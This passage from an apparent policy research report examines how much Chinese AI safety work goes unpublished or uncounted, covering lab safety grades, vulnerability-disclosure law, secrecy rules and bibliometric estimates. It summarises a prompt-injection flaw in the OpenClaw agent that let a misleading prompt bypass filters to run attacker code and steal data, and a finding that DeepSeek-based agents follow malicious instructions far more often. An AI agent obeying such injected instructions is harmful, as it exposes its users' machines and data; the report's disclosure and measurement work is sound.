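| Alibaba | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba rank at the bottom for risk assessment, but for current harms they rank just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta and xAI. A company that did no safety work would be unlikely to get that result, so the table supports the view that these two companies disclose little of their safety work.

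A good grade for current harms is weaker evidence of safety work than it looks, and it doesn't show that anyone at Zhipu has checked whether a model would help make a pathogen. Only four of the nine indicators are benchmarks, and others cover matters such as watermarking and past incidents, which lowered several American companies' grades. The benchmarks mostly test for ordinary misbehaviour, and one reviewer said that passing them shows only basic functionality. Chinese law already requires companies to test for much of this misbehaviour.

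DeepSeek does badly in both columns, and it also did badly in American government tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in both security and performance. Remler cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Both sources come from a country that sees DeepSeek as a rival, but a 12-fold gap is too large to explain easily by bias in the choice of tests.

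A bad result in an outside test still doesn't prove that the company did no safety work. Some safeguards, such as the filters that screen requests to a company's own chatbot, are separate from the model, so a tester who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere doesn't test those filters. Outside testers are also slow. By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models came out.

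The evidence suggests that companies disclose little of their safety work. The R1 paper revealed a large dataset that DeepSeek had never described, and the press report indicates that there may be more. Zhipu may also have benefited from replying to the survey, since the reviewers credited it with some useful preparation for incidents and for risks from using its own models internally.

Accounts from people in the industry, however, suggest that Chinese labs do little unpublished work on severe risks. Graylin and colleagues report from conversations in Shanghai in July 2026 that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Several people argued that American limits on chip exports make this worse, because a lab short of computing power has less left for testing. They want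 the limits lifted, which gives them a reason to say this, but it would be a strange argument to make if the labs were secretly doing a lot of testing.

Chinese AI companies do a lot of work on harmful content and ordinary misuse but publish little of it. They probably do little work on severe risks, though DeepSeek's tests and Zhipu's delay suggest that this has begun to change. A legal duty to publish would show fairly quickly how much work companies have left unpublished. Companies that already had results would release detailed reports within weeks, with test dates from before the rule, while the others would start with thin reports on tests done after it. However, Chinese law also restricts what companies can say about security flaws, so they might not be free to publish everything they find.

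### What American companies hold back

American companies don't publish all their safety work either. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company lets independent experts review its safety tests. Companies everywhere rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights from theft. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

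The gaps also vary a lot between American companies. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. xAI received an overall grade of F, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

Most of the difference in disclosure between the two countries comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish system cards or model cards with their main models. These cards describe the tests each company ran before release and the results. The reviewers credited the three companies with recording how they tested, including tests on versions of a model that don't refuse requests, which show what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. Outsiders can use this detail to challenge the tests, but they can't challenge DeepSeek's reported evaluation in the same way because they don't know which questions it asked.

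System cards usually appear on company websites, so ETO's data would normally miss them too. A researcher could download them in an afternoon to add to a count.

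## Do Chinese researchers publish safety results differently from capabilities results?

Chinese authors have a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research as a whole, at least in English-language data. ETO noted this in its figures for 2018 to 2023, when 12% of safety articles had a Chinese-affiliated author. It didn't give China's share of all AI articles for those years, so measuring the gap requires other figures.

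ETO attributes 18% of top-cited safety articles to Chinese authors, compared with 31% of top-cited AI articles overall. Counting all articles rather than only the top-cited ones, CSET's 2023 study of search methods attributed 38% of AI papers since 2010 to China, or roughly 23% when papers containing Chinese text were excluded. By either comparison, China's share of safety research is a little over half its share of AI research. American authors have a larger share of safety research than of AI research as a whole.

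Chinese researchers may write fewer safety papers, or they may publish more of their safety work in Chinese or not at all. ETO's data lack Chinese journals for every AI subject, so that omission can't explain the gap by itself. Chinese researchers would also have to keep a larger share of their safety work out of English than of their other AI work.

Chinese researchers would also have to publish safety work differently on a large scale to explain their low share of it in ETO's data. Of every 100 top-cited safety articles, 18 have Chinese authors and 82 don't, a ratio of 0.22. For AI as a whole, the split is 31 to 69, a ratio of 0.45. If Chinese researchers did as much safety work, relative to their other AI work, as everyone else, a Chinese safety article would have to be only about half as likely as other Chinese AI articles to appear in ETO's data.

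Citation data show no sign that Chinese groups send only their best safety work to English-language venues. If they did, the Chinese articles in ETO's data should be unusually well cited. China's share of top-cited safety articles is 1.5 times its share of all safety articles, but the American ratio is almost the same.

### Rules for judging researchers

In February 2020 China's science ministry issued trial measures against judging researchers by how many papers they publish. Under the measures, evaluators of basic research should consider a small number of representative works, at least a third of which should in principle come from domestic journals.

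This could move some results into Chinese, but the measures treat safety and capabilities alike and don't require papers to be in Chinese. A domestic journal is one published in China, and the ministry favours those with international influence, many of which publish in English. The measures also count papers presented at top conferences, in China or abroad, as high-quality work.

Those conferences still matter a great deal in computer science. The China Computer Federation's list of recommended venues, which many departments use in hiring and promotion, puts the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in its top class, along with the leading security conferences. A group that finds a new attack on language models therefore has at least as many prestigious English-language outlets as a group that finds a better way to train them.

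No study seems to have examined whether the measures moved AI papers into Chinese journals. They can't have held back English-language safety research much, since ETO's count of Chinese safety articles grew 365% between 2019 and 2024. Researchers who need a domestic paper may submit a survey or an applied study and save their strongest result for a conference. It is unknown whether they choose safety papers as their domestic papers more often than capabilities papers.

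### Rules on software flaws

China's rules on software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can exploit) could affect safety research more directly, because finding ways to break AI systems is a large part of safety research and has no close equivalent in capabilities research. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reproduces the full text in machine translation.

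The rules cover "network products (including hardware and software)" and apply to companies that provide these products, network operators, and anyone in China who looks for or publishes flaws in them. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry's database for these reports, the NVDB, opened on the day the rules took effect, according to SESEC.

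Article 9 limits what researchers can publish:

- They must wait until the product's maker has a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must negotiate with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then decide.
- They may not exaggerate a flaw's danger or release tools made for exploiting it in harmful ways.
- During major national events they need the police ministry's consent to publish at all.
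- They may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, people and organisations that handle flaws can receive a warning for breaches such as failing to prevent leaks, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if they refuse to correct the problem.

Most of these limits apply in any language. An article in a Chinese journal that reveals an unpatched flaw breaks the rules just as an English one does. The exception is the clause about foreigners, which, read literally, could cover a researcher who submits such a paper to a conference abroad, because foreign reviewers would see it. The rules are therefore more likely to keep a result unpublished than to move it into a Chinese journal.

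The best-known case involves Log4j, a widely used logging library. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in it and told its maintainers privately on 24 November 2021. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry acted under the new rules or under its contract with the company.

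Scott and colleagues also looked for a wider effect. Software companies usually credit the people who report flaws to them, so the team collected these credits from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. They checked whether credits to Chinese researchers fell after the rules appeared in draft in July 2020, after they were published a year later, or after they took effect. They found some effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. The first date also coincided with new American sanctions on China, so a fall then would be hard to attribute to the rules.

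In *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council report, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found a clearer change inside China. The CNVD, a database run by the national computer emergency centre, published fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems. They think flaws were being withheld until patches were ready. They also found that 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year to a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Research of this kind goes to the state first and may never be published.

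### Do the rules cover AI models?

These findings all concern ordinary software, and the rules never mention AI models. They are vague even for ordinary software. Scott and colleagues point out that the rules set no minimum severity for reporting and don't make clear who counts as a provider.

Chinese authorities have since brought AI software into the vulnerability system. The industry ministry's database has a section for AI products, called CAIVD. In July 2026 the ministry warned through the database that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent users' location and identity data to a remote server without consent, as TMTPost's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* reports. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes a 2 April bulletin, from the database linked to the Ministry of State Security, on a surge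 in AI-related flaws over ten days in late March.

The Claude Code warning was about the program around a model, and the rules are harder to apply to a flaw in the model itself. If a researcher finds that a certain phrase makes a company's chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the company can block the phrase, and Article 9 makes some sense. If the researcher's method works on most language models, there is no single maker to notify and probably no complete fix, so under a strict reading the researcher could never publish. With a model whose weights anyone can download, the maker can release a safer version but can't repair existing copies.

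Some Chinese companies use the word for vulnerability (漏洞) broadly enough to include such cases. *大模型安全漏洞报告* ("Report on security vulnerabilities in large models"), from the security company Qihoo 360, lists poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model). Safety researchers publish on all three. But a company's usage doesn't determine what the law covers, and there seems to be no public case of the authorities applying the rules to an academic paper about a model.

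### The OpenClaw disclosures

Chinese researchers' work on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, shows what they can publish under these rules. On 16 March, ChainCatcher's *The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology collaborates with universities* (2026) reported that researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University had found a serious flaw in it. OpenClaw runs commands written by a language model on the user's computer, but it didn't properly sanitize the model's output. An attacker could use a misleading prompt to bypass the filters, run their own code on the machine and steal data. The team confirmed the attack with several widely used models.

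ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the team sent suggested repairs to the ministry's AI database and to the project's GitHub community. Bitpush's *China Information and Communication Research Institute, in collaboration with universities* has nearly the same text and cites only "market reports". Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, is a better source. It confirms that the three institutions disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch, but it doesn't describe the channels they used.

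If that route is right, the researchers told the ministry as well as the maintainers, which Alibaba had apparently failed to do. The rules allowed them to contact foreign maintainers because the maintainers are the product's provider.

Other teams also published security work on OpenClaw. On 30 March, Qihoo 360 announced a different flaw, in the code that processes media files, and said it had advised the developers on fixing it, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026). The company estimated that over 170,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and at risk. It later published an English-language report, 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, on more than 20 flaws in OpenClaw and related products. Tsinghua University and Ant Group released a framework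 for securing the agent at each stage of its use.

The disclosures show that the rules don't stop Chinese researchers from publishing flaws in AI software, including software developed abroad. But they are weak evidence of how much researchers hold back, since undisclosed flaws are invisible. Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier findings by the security company Recorded Future that the Ministry of State Security's database delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers working for the state could use them. Cary and Del Rosso also link Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of the two universities in the OpenClaw disclosure, to Chinese military hacking campaigns.

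Even an openly disclosed safety finding may not appear in a count of safety research. The CAICT team disclosed its finding in a vulnerability report with a suggested fix, which neither ETO nor Concordia AI would normally count as a paper. A team that makes a model better at programming has more reason to write one, because teams usually announce such results in a technical report or conference paper.

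### Secrecy and military work

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, includes science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets. It requires government bodies and institutions to check information for secrets before they release it. Universities and research institutes commonly ask authors to complete a confidentiality review before submitting a paper.

Like the evaluation measures, this law doesn't treat safety research as a separate category. A reviewer at a defence university would probably worry more about a paper on guiding drones than one on explaining an image classifier's decisions. If so, secrecy removes more capabilities work than safety work from the public record and makes China's share of safety research look larger relative to its share of AI research.

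There are exceptions. A test that shows how to fool a military recognition system is safety research under ETO's definition, and the army would have good reason to keep it secret. Chinese military journals openly discuss unreliable AI, but mostly in general terms.

Military researchers also publish most of their AI work in Chinese, whatever the subject, which lowers China's totals in English-language data for both safety and capabilities. This practice would explain the gap only if military institutions did an unusually large share of China's safety research, and there is no count of their safety papers to check that.

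### Work for readers in China

Safety topics tied to Chinese law and policy are the most likely to appear only in Chinese. Advice on passing the internet regulator's assessment is useful mainly to companies that have to pass it, while a new method for training language models is useful to engineers anywhere. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance") says that Chinese industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action, and offers the report as a guide.

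Some authors choose a venue to suit each piece. Zhang Taolüe, a law professor at Tongji University, co-wrote an article in *Science* in 2025 on governing open-source AI in general. He then co-wrote a paper for Chinese policymakers with his colleague Liao Huijiao, which proposes a permanent centre in China to assess the risks of open-source models. AI Safety in China summarised the second paper in English.

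Senior computer scientists do something similar. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Lab, co-wrote the 2021 article on the risks of artificial general intelligence in the *Chinese Journal of Engineering Science*. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that its arguments were not especially new but it mattered because of Gao's influence with the government. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to warn an international audience about extreme risks.

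Official warnings reach far more people than safety or capabilities papers do. The Ministry of State Security titled its advice on OpenClaw "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase then got over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Capabilities research has no counterpart to such notices, but they are public guidance and would not normally count as research.

CAICT's testing is closer to research, and it is moving towards subjects that English-speaking safety researchers study. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe tasks reliably. CAICT had not yet said when it would test for the full list of frontier risks. If it runs those tests and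 keeps publishing anonymous results in Chinese, English-language data will miss more frontier safety work.

The same people often work on both kinds of output. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and made Zhou Bowen its chair. Zhou also directs Shanghai AI Lab, which publishes much of its safety research on arXiv in English. So the choice of language seems to depend more on a topic's readers than on any general reluctance to publish safety results abroad.

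### Safety research in English

Counts by ETO and Concordia AI show that Chinese groups publish a lot of technical safety research in English. Sheehan describes a growing number of papers on alignment and robustness from leading Chinese universities, many building on work at Western universities. Researchers who want to join the discussion with Western researchers have little reason to write in Chinese.

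China's leading AI companies publish relatively little safety research, as Sheehan also notes, which may explain much of the gap. American companies contribute heavily to ETO's safety data, and the three largest producers in the 2018 to 2023 release were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish detailed reports on how they build their models, which adds to China's English-language capabilities research but much less to its safety research.

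For universities, the evidence favours the simpler explanation that Chinese researchers write fewer safety papers relative to their other AI work. The rules give university groups no strong reason to publish alignment results in Chinese and capabilities results in English. Much of the work on governance, content control and standards, however, probably never appears in English. ETO's classifier may also miss some Chinese safety papers that use the word "security", which would make the gap look larger than it is.

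### How to measure the difference

No published study seems to have directly measured whether Chinese researchers publish safety and capabilities results differently. A fairly simple test would be to count one institution's safety papers in Chinese and in English for a given year, divide the Chinese count by the English count, and do the same for its capabilities papers. Dividing the safety ratio by the capabilities ratio gives a score. A score of 1 means that the institution publishes the same share of its work in Chinese for both subjects, and a higher score means that the share is larger for safety.

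Suppose a university published 200 capabilities papers in Chinese and 400 in English, and 30 safety papers in Chinese and 40 in English. The ratio of Chinese to English papers is 0.5 for capabilities and 0.75 for safety. Dividing the safety ratio by the capabilities ratio gives a score of 1.5.

The test has to compare safety and capabilities papers from the same institution because institutions differ so much in where they publish. China's security forces published almost all their AI papers in CNKI, while the Seven Sons defence universities published about half of theirs elsewhere. If the security forces did a larger share of China's safety research than of its capabilities research, a national comparison would make it look as if researchers prefer to publish safety work in Chinese, even if every institution treated both subjects alike. The papers also have to come from the same years, because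 Chinese universities have shifted towards publishing in English over time.

The score would also show whether researchers' choice of language could explain the whole gap in ETO's data. For that, safety papers would have to be half as likely as capabilities papers to appear in English. If half of an institution's capabilities papers are in English, only a quarter of its safety papers would be. The institution would then have three Chinese safety papers for every English one, compared with one for one in capabilities, so its score would be 3. In general, if p is the share of capabilities papers in English, the required score is (2 − p)/(1 − p), which is never below 2. This assumes ETO's data contain all the English papers and none of the Chinese ones. A typical score of 1.5 would mean that language explains only part of the gap.

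Deciding which papers count as capabilities research is the hardest step. Comparing papers on neighbouring topics would help, such as those that make image classifiers more accurate and those that make them more robust, since the same groups often write both. Surveys need a separate count because Chinese journals publish many of them, and a high score could otherwise reflect the type of article rather than the subject.

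Running the test for several years would help to separate the possible causes, because each predicts a different pattern.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation measures | Safety and capabilities papers both move towards domestic journals | After February 2020 |
| Vulnerability rules | Fewer papers on attacks in either language, with little change in alignment | After September 2021 |
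| Secrecy | Fewer papers from defence institutions, probably more so in capabilities | Any year |
| Chinese regulation | More Chinese papers on content control, assessment and governance | Mainly after August 2023, when the generative AI rules took effect |

The score can't detect papers that nobody published. If the vulnerability rules led researchers to drop papers on attacks, the Chinese and English counts could fall together and leave the score unchanged. A researcher could compare the number of attack papers with the number of alignment papers at each Chinese institution before and after September 2021, and do the same for American universities. If attack papers fell relative to alignment papers only in China, that would suggest the rules were responsible.

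## How far could the missing work change comparisons between countries?

Adding the missing articles would probably raise China's share of AI safety research, broadly defined, from 12% to between 15% and 21%. The United States would still lead on ETO's older figures. On the newer ones, China would match it if English-venue data include 57% of Chinese work, which is possible. Counts of top-cited articles would change much less. Nobody has measured coverage for safety research, so every coverage figure here is an assumption.

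### The break-even point

Of the roughly 45,000 safety articles in ETO's release for 2018 to 2023, 12% (about 5,400) had Chinese-affiliated authors and 30% (about 13,500) had American-affiliated ones.

If English-venue data hold half of China's comparable work, China's full total is 5,400 ÷ 0.5, or 10,800 articles. The extra 5,400 articles also raise the world total to 50,400, so China's share rises to 10,800 ÷ 50,400, or 21%, rather than doubling.

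| Assumed coverage of Chinese work | Chinese articles | World total | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ETO's figures as they stand) | 5,400 | 45,000 | 12% | 30% |
| 67% | 8,060 | 47,660 | 17% | 28% |
| 50% | 10,800 | 50,400 | 21% | 27% |
| 40% | 13,500 | 53,100 | 25% | 25% |

If s is China's share of the work in the data and c is the fraction of Chinese work that the data include, China's corrected share is s ÷ (s + c × (1 − s)). This treats the counts for all other countries as complete, which they aren't.

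If the older figures include only 40% of China's articles, China and the United States have published the same number. This break-even point is China's count divided by the American count, 5,400 ÷ 13,500, and China would need 8,100 missing articles to match the American count. In ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, the break-even point is 6,772 ÷ 11,829, or 57%, and China would need only about 5,060 missing articles. Each country would then have about 19% of the world total.

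The newer break-even point is probably the better guide, because ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019 to 2024 figures use more accurate data on authors' affiliations. But this also means that some of the increase from 40% to 57% came from better data rather than a change in research.

Joint papers count in full for each country, but splitting the credit equally would not change the difference between the two totals. Suppose 1,000 of the safety articles had both American and Chinese authors (an invented number) and each country got half credit. China would have 4,900 articles and the United States 13,000, and the difference would still be 8,100. Nearly all the missing articles would count for China alone. Xie and Freeman (2019), in *Bigger Than You Thought*, took a random sample of 10,000 Chinese-language articles from CNKI. Every article had a Chinese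 address, and 9,957 had only Chinese names.

The world total already includes some Chinese articles that are not counted as China's because their records have no usable affiliation. If all 5,400 missing articles in the 50% case were of this kind, the world total would stay at 45,000 and China's share would be 24% instead of 21%. Some American articles are missing from the US count for the same reason, so the real effect is smaller.

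### Which coverage is plausible?

Missing work is comparable only if ETO would have counted it if it had held the records. The work must meet ETO's definition of safety, come from the same years and be the same type of publication. Our World in Data lists the types in the underlying CSET data as journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints, so theses, regulators' files and CAICT's certificates are not comparable. A Chinese article that repeats an English paper by the same group adds no new work.

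The journal figures that Zhang and colleagues cite imply that English-language data include about 42% of Chinese articles in the natural sciences. The share should be higher for AI, where more of the work is in English. CSET's 2023 study of search methods would put it at about 50% if all the papers with Chinese text came from China. CSET's *Counting AI Research* compares AI counts with and without CNKI, but nobody has done the same for AI safety.

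The only figure for safety itself is the rough estimate of 3,300 journal articles in CNKI. If all of them are missing from ETO's data, coverage is 62% on the older figures and 67% on the newer ones. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which would put coverage between 45% and 77% on the older figures and between 51% and 80% on the newer ones.

The 40% case is unlikely because it would take 1,350 missing articles a year, more than ten times the roughly 125 a year on AI ethics that Han Ning found in CNKI. Articles on robustness and explainability would fill part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The break-even point on the newer figures, 57%, is harder to rule out because it falls inside the range and would take about 840 missing articles a year. The CNKI estimate also stops around 2021, so the true number of missing articles could be near the top of the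 range.

Coverage of 50% to 80% is a reasonable guess for safety in ETO's broad sense, and it gives China a share of 15% to 21% on the older figures and almost the same range on the newer ones. Coverage of frontier safety papers is probably higher, because the groups that can work on large models mostly publish in English. A break-even point can't be calculated for frontier safety, because Concordia AI's list has no American counterpart.

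### Missing American and European work

English-venue data also miss some American work, and a fair comparison has to correct for that. The two countries are level when China's coverage divided by American coverage equals the break-even figure. If the data hold only 80% of comparable American work (another assumption), China's coverage would have to be as low as 46% on the newer figures, or 32% on the older ones, for the two countries to be level.

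The correction changes the shares as well. Take the older figures, with coverage of 50% for China and 80% for both the United States and Europe, and leave every other country as it is:

- China has 10,800 articles.
- The United States has 16,875.
- Europe has 10,125.
- The world total is 55,800.

China's share is then 19% instead of 21%, and the American share is still 30%. The missing American work offsets nearly all the share the United States would otherwise lose.

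There is some reason to think the gap in coverage of American work is growing. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses OpenAlex and splits the credit for joint papers. It finds that China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% to nearly 36%, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to under 25%. Hung attributes part of the American decline to researchers moving from universities to companies, whose output is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If he is right, some of China's apparent lead in AI as a whole comes from missing American work. The same could be true of safety, where company laboratories do much of the American research.

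Language accounts for most of Europe's missing work. ETO's data leaves out German and French articles with no English title or abstract, just as it does Chinese ones. Xie and Freeman faced the same problem with Scopus, which in 2017 listed 1,844 journals in languages other than English and Chinese and left out many more. They argue that this matters little because the Chinese-language scientific literature is so much larger than the literature in any other non-English language.

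### A precedent from science as a whole

It seems wrong either to count a short survey in a provincial journal as equal to a NeurIPS paper or to leave it out. Xie and Freeman tried to find a weight in between for journal articles in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics.

They began with Scopus, where China had 18.0% of the articles published in 2016 when credit was assigned by authors' addresses. They thought this ignored Chinese researchers working abroad, so they assigned half the credit by address and half by authors' names, which they used as a sign of where people came from. This raised China's share to 23.3%.

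Xie and Freeman next added the Chinese-language journals. CNKI had about 1.6 million articles from 2016 that were not in Scopus, roughly as many as Scopus had altogether. If each one counted the same as a Scopus article, China would have 62% of the world's scientific articles. They rejected equal weighting because CNKI articles had 9 references on average, compared with 42 in Scopus, and nearly 45% of CNKI articles from 2013 had received no citations by the end of 2016, compared with 29% in Scopus.

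They used citations to decide how much weight to give a CNKI article relative to a Scopus article. Over three years, 2013 Scopus articles averaged 9.2 citations from other Scopus articles, and 2013 CNKI articles averaged 2.3 from other CNKI articles, which gave a CNKI article a weight of about 0.25. They then estimated that Scopus articles had received about 3.3 million citations from CNKI articles, while CNKI articles had received only about 32,000 from Scopus articles. Including these citations lowered the weight to 0.20. With that weight, China's share of world science was 35.9%, twice the figure they started with.

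The correction for names doesn't apply to safety counts, because ETO assigns papers to countries by address. The language correction alone gives (0.18 + 0.20) ÷ 1.20, or about 32%.

Counting each missing article as a fifth of an article has a much smaller effect on safety research, because the assumed number of missing articles is smaller relative to the world total. On ETO's older figures, China's share would be 13% with 67% coverage, 14% with 50% and 15% with 40%. China would draw level with the United States only if coverage were as low as 12%, or 21% on the newer figures, and nothing suggests that it is that low.

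Quartz's *The world has underestimated China's rise as a scientific power* reports an objection from the study's critics that many of the Chinese papers appear in weaker journals and don't contribute equally to scientific progress. Counting each Chinese-language article at a weight of 0.20 already addresses much of this objection.

It is less clear that citations are the right way to set the weight. Xie and Freeman point out that the ratio of references per article, 9 to 42, is also about a fifth, and take this as a second sign that CNKI articles contain less information. But the two figures are not independent, because when articles have short reference lists, even good articles collect fewer citations. Fewer scientists read Chinese, which also lowers citations whatever the quality of the work. Both points suggest that 0.20 is too low.

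Other evidence suggests that China's ranking is too high. The Wire China's *Measuring and Mis-measuring China's Scientific Rise* (2022) describes Chinese universities trying to raise their citation counts by any means, and politics influencing whom researchers cite. Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country. According to 190researchblog's *Reassessing scientific dominance*, this "home bias" inflates China's ranking. The post summarises a method for measuring the bias by the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay.

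The biggest problem with applying Xie and Freeman's figures to AI is that they leave out conference papers. Much of the best AI research appears at conferences, and according to CSET, China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences grew from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019. A correction that adds Chinese journals but ignores conferences overstates how much of China's AI research is in Chinese. Xie and Freeman's data also show that researchers at China's highest-ranked universities published more in English and less in Chinese over time, while those at less prestigious universities kept up their Chinese output. English-language data therefore probably cover leading groups better now than the 2016 figures imply.

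### Why top-cited counts move least

On ETO's older figures, the top-cited tenth contains 4,500 safety articles, about 810 with Chinese-affiliated authors and 1,980 with American-affiliated authors. Adding 5,400 Chinese articles, as in the 50% case, increases the top tenth to 5,040. If none of the added articles has enough citations to qualify, the 540 new places go to existing articles that ranked just below the cutoff. Chinese-affiliated authors probably wrote between 12% and 18% of those, so China's share would stay between 17% and 18%.

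Now assume instead that the added articles get as many citations as the rest, so that one in ten reaches the top group. China gains 540 top-cited articles and its share rises to 27%, against 39% for the United States. On ETO's newer figures, which count 1,643 top-cited American articles and 916 Chinese ones, the same assumption would raise the Chinese total to 1,593, almost closing the gap.

The effect on comparisons between countries depends on how often people cite the missing articles, which we can't tell from the data. Xie and Freeman's estimates imply that more than 99% of the citations to CNKI articles came from other CNKI articles, so a database without CNKI would miss nearly all of those citations. The top-cited count seems robust to missing Chinese work partly because the citations to that work are missing too.

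Language affects citations even within a single journal. *Chinese-language articles are biased in citations* criticises a study that found no significant difference in citations between Chinese and English articles in the same journals. Scholars prefer to cite work in their own language, so a fair test has to account for the language of the scholars citing the articles.

Counting the missing citations would also raise the totals for Chinese papers that are already in English. Xie and Freeman report that 38% of the references from CNKI articles to international journals go to work by Chinese researchers, who receive only 19% of citations overall. Most of the added citations would still go to other countries' papers.

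The circularity is only partial, though, because there is evidence that American researchers do lead in influential safety work. In *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, CSET found that the two countries had equal numbers of the world's top 5% of AI publications by 2019. But China's highly cited papers were concentrated in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while the American ones were concentrated in subjects that included AI ethics and safety.

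Another comparison suggests that including CNKI makes little difference to counts of highly cited papers. CSET compared its counts of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. ASPI, using Web of Science, put China ahead, while CSET put the United States ahead even though its corpus included CNKI. The two also differed in how they found papers, divided credit and set the citation threshold, and those choices together mattered more than whether the data included Chinese journals.

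### The effect on emphasis

A comparison of emphasis asks how much of a country's AI research goes to safety. Missing work affects it in a different way, because it can shrink the top and the bottom of the fraction at once. Suppose a country has S safety papers and K capabilities papers, and the data hold a share a of the first and b of the second. The data then show a × S safety papers and b × K capabilities papers, which gives:

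observed ratio = true ratio × (coverage of safety ÷ coverage of capabilities)

If a country has 1,000 safety papers and 10,000 capabilities papers, its true ratio of safety to capabilities papers is 0.10. If coverage is 40% for safety and 60% for capabilities, the data include 400 and 6,000 papers, a ratio of 0.067, and the true ratio is 1.5 times the observed one. If coverage is 50% for both, the data include 500 and 5,000 papers, so the ratio is still 0.10 even though each count is half the true number.

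This makes emphasis safer to compare than totals, as long as researchers choose between Chinese and English in much the same way for safety and capabilities work. There is no strong evidence that university groups treat the two differently, though Chinese work on governance and content control probably stays in Chinese more often. Only the difference between two countries' coverage ratios affects the comparison. If English-venue data missed a fifth of all American AI research, safety and capabilities alike, the American ratio would not change.

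Some comparisons measure safety papers as a share of all AI papers, including applications such as software that reads medical scans. Adding Chinese journals can then raise China's safety count but lower its safety share. ETO counts nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million. CSET's study of search methods suggests that China's share of AI papers is 23% when papers with Chinese text are excluded, which would give it about 460,000 AI articles. Its 6,772 safety articles would then be about 1.5% of its AI research.

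If Chinese journals added another 460,000 AI articles, 4,000 of them about safety, China's safety count would rise by 59%, to 10,772. Its AI total would double to 920,000, so the safety share would fall to 1.2%. The share would rise only if more than 1.5% of the added articles, or at least 6,800, were about safety.

Most of the added articles could easily be about applications of AI. Xie and Freeman compared Chinese-language and English-language output in 12 narrow fields. Chinese-language papers declined in fields including mathematics and optics, but increased in seven, including oncology and paediatrics, where Chinese doctors are an important audience. AI work for hospitals, factories and farms also has Chinese practitioners as readers. A researcher who wants to know how China divides its effort between safety and capabilities should leave applications out of the denominator. Otherwise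 the result will mostly reflect how many application papers Chinese journals publish.

Growth rates are also distorted if coverage changes between the two years being compared, and Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAlex held a much smaller share of Chinese journal articles in recent years than around 2010. ETO's count of Chinese safety articles grew 365% between 2019 and 2024. If coverage rose from 50% to 60% over those years, true output grew about 290%. If coverage fell from 60% to 50%, output grew about 460%. American safety output grew 66% over the same period, so China's grew more than four times as fast in either case.

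## How can a researcher build a count that includes the missing work?

A fuller count has to combine English-language indexes, Chinese databases and documents collected by hand. It requires access to CNKI or a substitute, and people who read Chinese. The researcher has to decide what counts as safety research first, because that choice affects every later number.

### Fix the definition and the unit

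The two existing definitions, ETO's broad one and Concordia AI's narrow one, are good starting points because they let a researcher compare new results with old ones. Labeling each work under both takes little effort.

A researcher should count each set of results once, however many versions exist. A conference paper and a Chinese journal article that report the same experiment would then count as one work.

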